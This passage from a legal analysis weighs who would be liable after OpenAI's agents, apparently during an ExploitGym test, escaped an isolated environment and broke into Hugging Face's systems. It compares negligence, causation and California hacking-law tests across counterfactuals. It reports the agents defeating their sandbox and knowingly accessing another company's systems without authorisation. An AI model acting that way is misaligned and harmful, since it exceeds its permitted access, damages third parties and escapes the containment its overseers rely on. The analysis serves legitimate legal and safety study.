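OpenAI's best reply is that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents defeated it in ways nobody had known were possible. This resembles the factory's defence in *Doughty*, where nobody knew that the cover could make the cyanide erupt. The comparison would be stronger if the environment had held until July. Of the 80 alleged losses of control, only those that OpenAI knew or should have known about before the intrusion would help prove foreseeability. LASST's complaint lists an attack in May that came to light only after July, so Hugging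 Face would have to show that OpenAI should have discovered it sooner.

Hugging Face could still lose in England, because its losses look purely financial and OpenAI had not taken on any responsibility to protect it. Strict product liability would not help either, because it applies to products that somebody supplies. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI says it never meant to release the model.

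LASST's suit relies on the California law that bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. OpenAI developed and used the models, but it might argue that the law does not apply, because the law concerns AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff and LASST's complaint is about its own staff time.

Even if the bar applies, it does not prove what anyone at OpenAI knew. California's anti-hacking statute applies only if a person knowingly accesses a computer. The security expert Marcus Hutchins stressed the same requirement in hacking law generally in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST tries to meet this requirement by alleging that the agents themselves acted "knowingly", and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

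The claim about the agents' knowledge is less conventional than the claim about employees. Evidence that the agents recognised the access as unauthorised is easy to find, because they wrote it down. But a court would have to treat that as OpenAI's knowledge, and the usual rules for doing so concern what employees and other people know. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", a principle that is familiar when the agents are human. The claim about employees needs evidence that somebody suspected unauthorised access to other companies' systems and chose not to find out. The late May observations offer only partial support, because they show that a team knew of unauthorised internet access but not that it suspected an attack on another company.

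If anyone is liable for this incident, it is OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own*, wrote that nobody could yet say who is liable when an agent acts without human orders, but for this incident that overstates the uncertainty. It is unclear whether OpenAI was careless, what its staff knew and which claimants the law protects. Only the first of these questions has much to do with the agents' autonomy.

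### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose first that an outside customer, perhaps a bank testing its defences, pays OpenAI to run ExploitGym and writes the instructions. OpenAI still runs the agents, with the same safeguards missing, and could have prevented just as much as before. But because the customer commissioned the project, both the film cases and the UK Government's view of prompts would favour treating it as the arranger. The arrangements test would therefore move responsibility from OpenAI to a customer that never saw the warning signs.

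OpenAI could still be liable under negligence tests. The customer might be liable too if, for example, a reasonable customer would have removed the tasks that looked impossible. In the real incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But only OpenAI knew its models' record, so the customer would probably not have been careless.

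Suppose instead that OpenAI had published the prototype's weights. If OpenAI still ran the test itself, every answer would stay the same. Publication matters because somebody else could download the model and run the test on rented computers. The last column of the table assumes that a stranger did this and carelessly lost control.

| Test | What happened | Customer sets the task | Stranger runs the published model |
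|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangements | OpenAI, if anyone | Probably the customer | Probably the stranger |
| But-for | OpenAI, if monitoring or a longer pause would have prevented the attack | OpenAI, and perhaps the customer | The stranger, and OpenAI if safer training would have prevented the attack |
| Intervening act | The agents' choices do not break the chain | The same | The same, but the stranger's conduct might |
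| Foreseeability | OpenAI probably should have foreseen the attack | The same for OpenAI, but probably not the customer | Depends on what OpenAI should have known at publication |
| California's bar | OpenAI cannot blame the agents' autonomy | Neither can the customer | Neither can the stranger, but OpenAI can blame the stranger |

Publishing the model weakens the case against OpenAI most on causation. OpenAI could not have monitored the stranger's agents or paused their test, and the stranger would have chosen the instructions and software around the model. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI should have trained the model differently or not published it. OpenAI could answer that the stranger would have used another model, and it has already said that open models will soon have similar capabilities. That answer would be weak for an attack in July 2026 if no equally capable model could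 be downloaded by then.

Responsibility also depends on the stranger's purpose. If the stranger carelessly lost control of a test, they did not choose to attack Hugging Face, so a court might hold both them and OpenAI responsible. If the stranger ordered the attack, OpenAI could compare itself to the UKJT's knife manufacturer. That comparison would be weaker if OpenAI had published a model that it knew attacked other people's systems without being asked.

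Hugging Face might never learn which of these had happened, because a stranger could delete the records and say nothing. In the real case, OpenAI had records of the agents' messages and reasoning, reran parts of the test and announced that the agents were its own.
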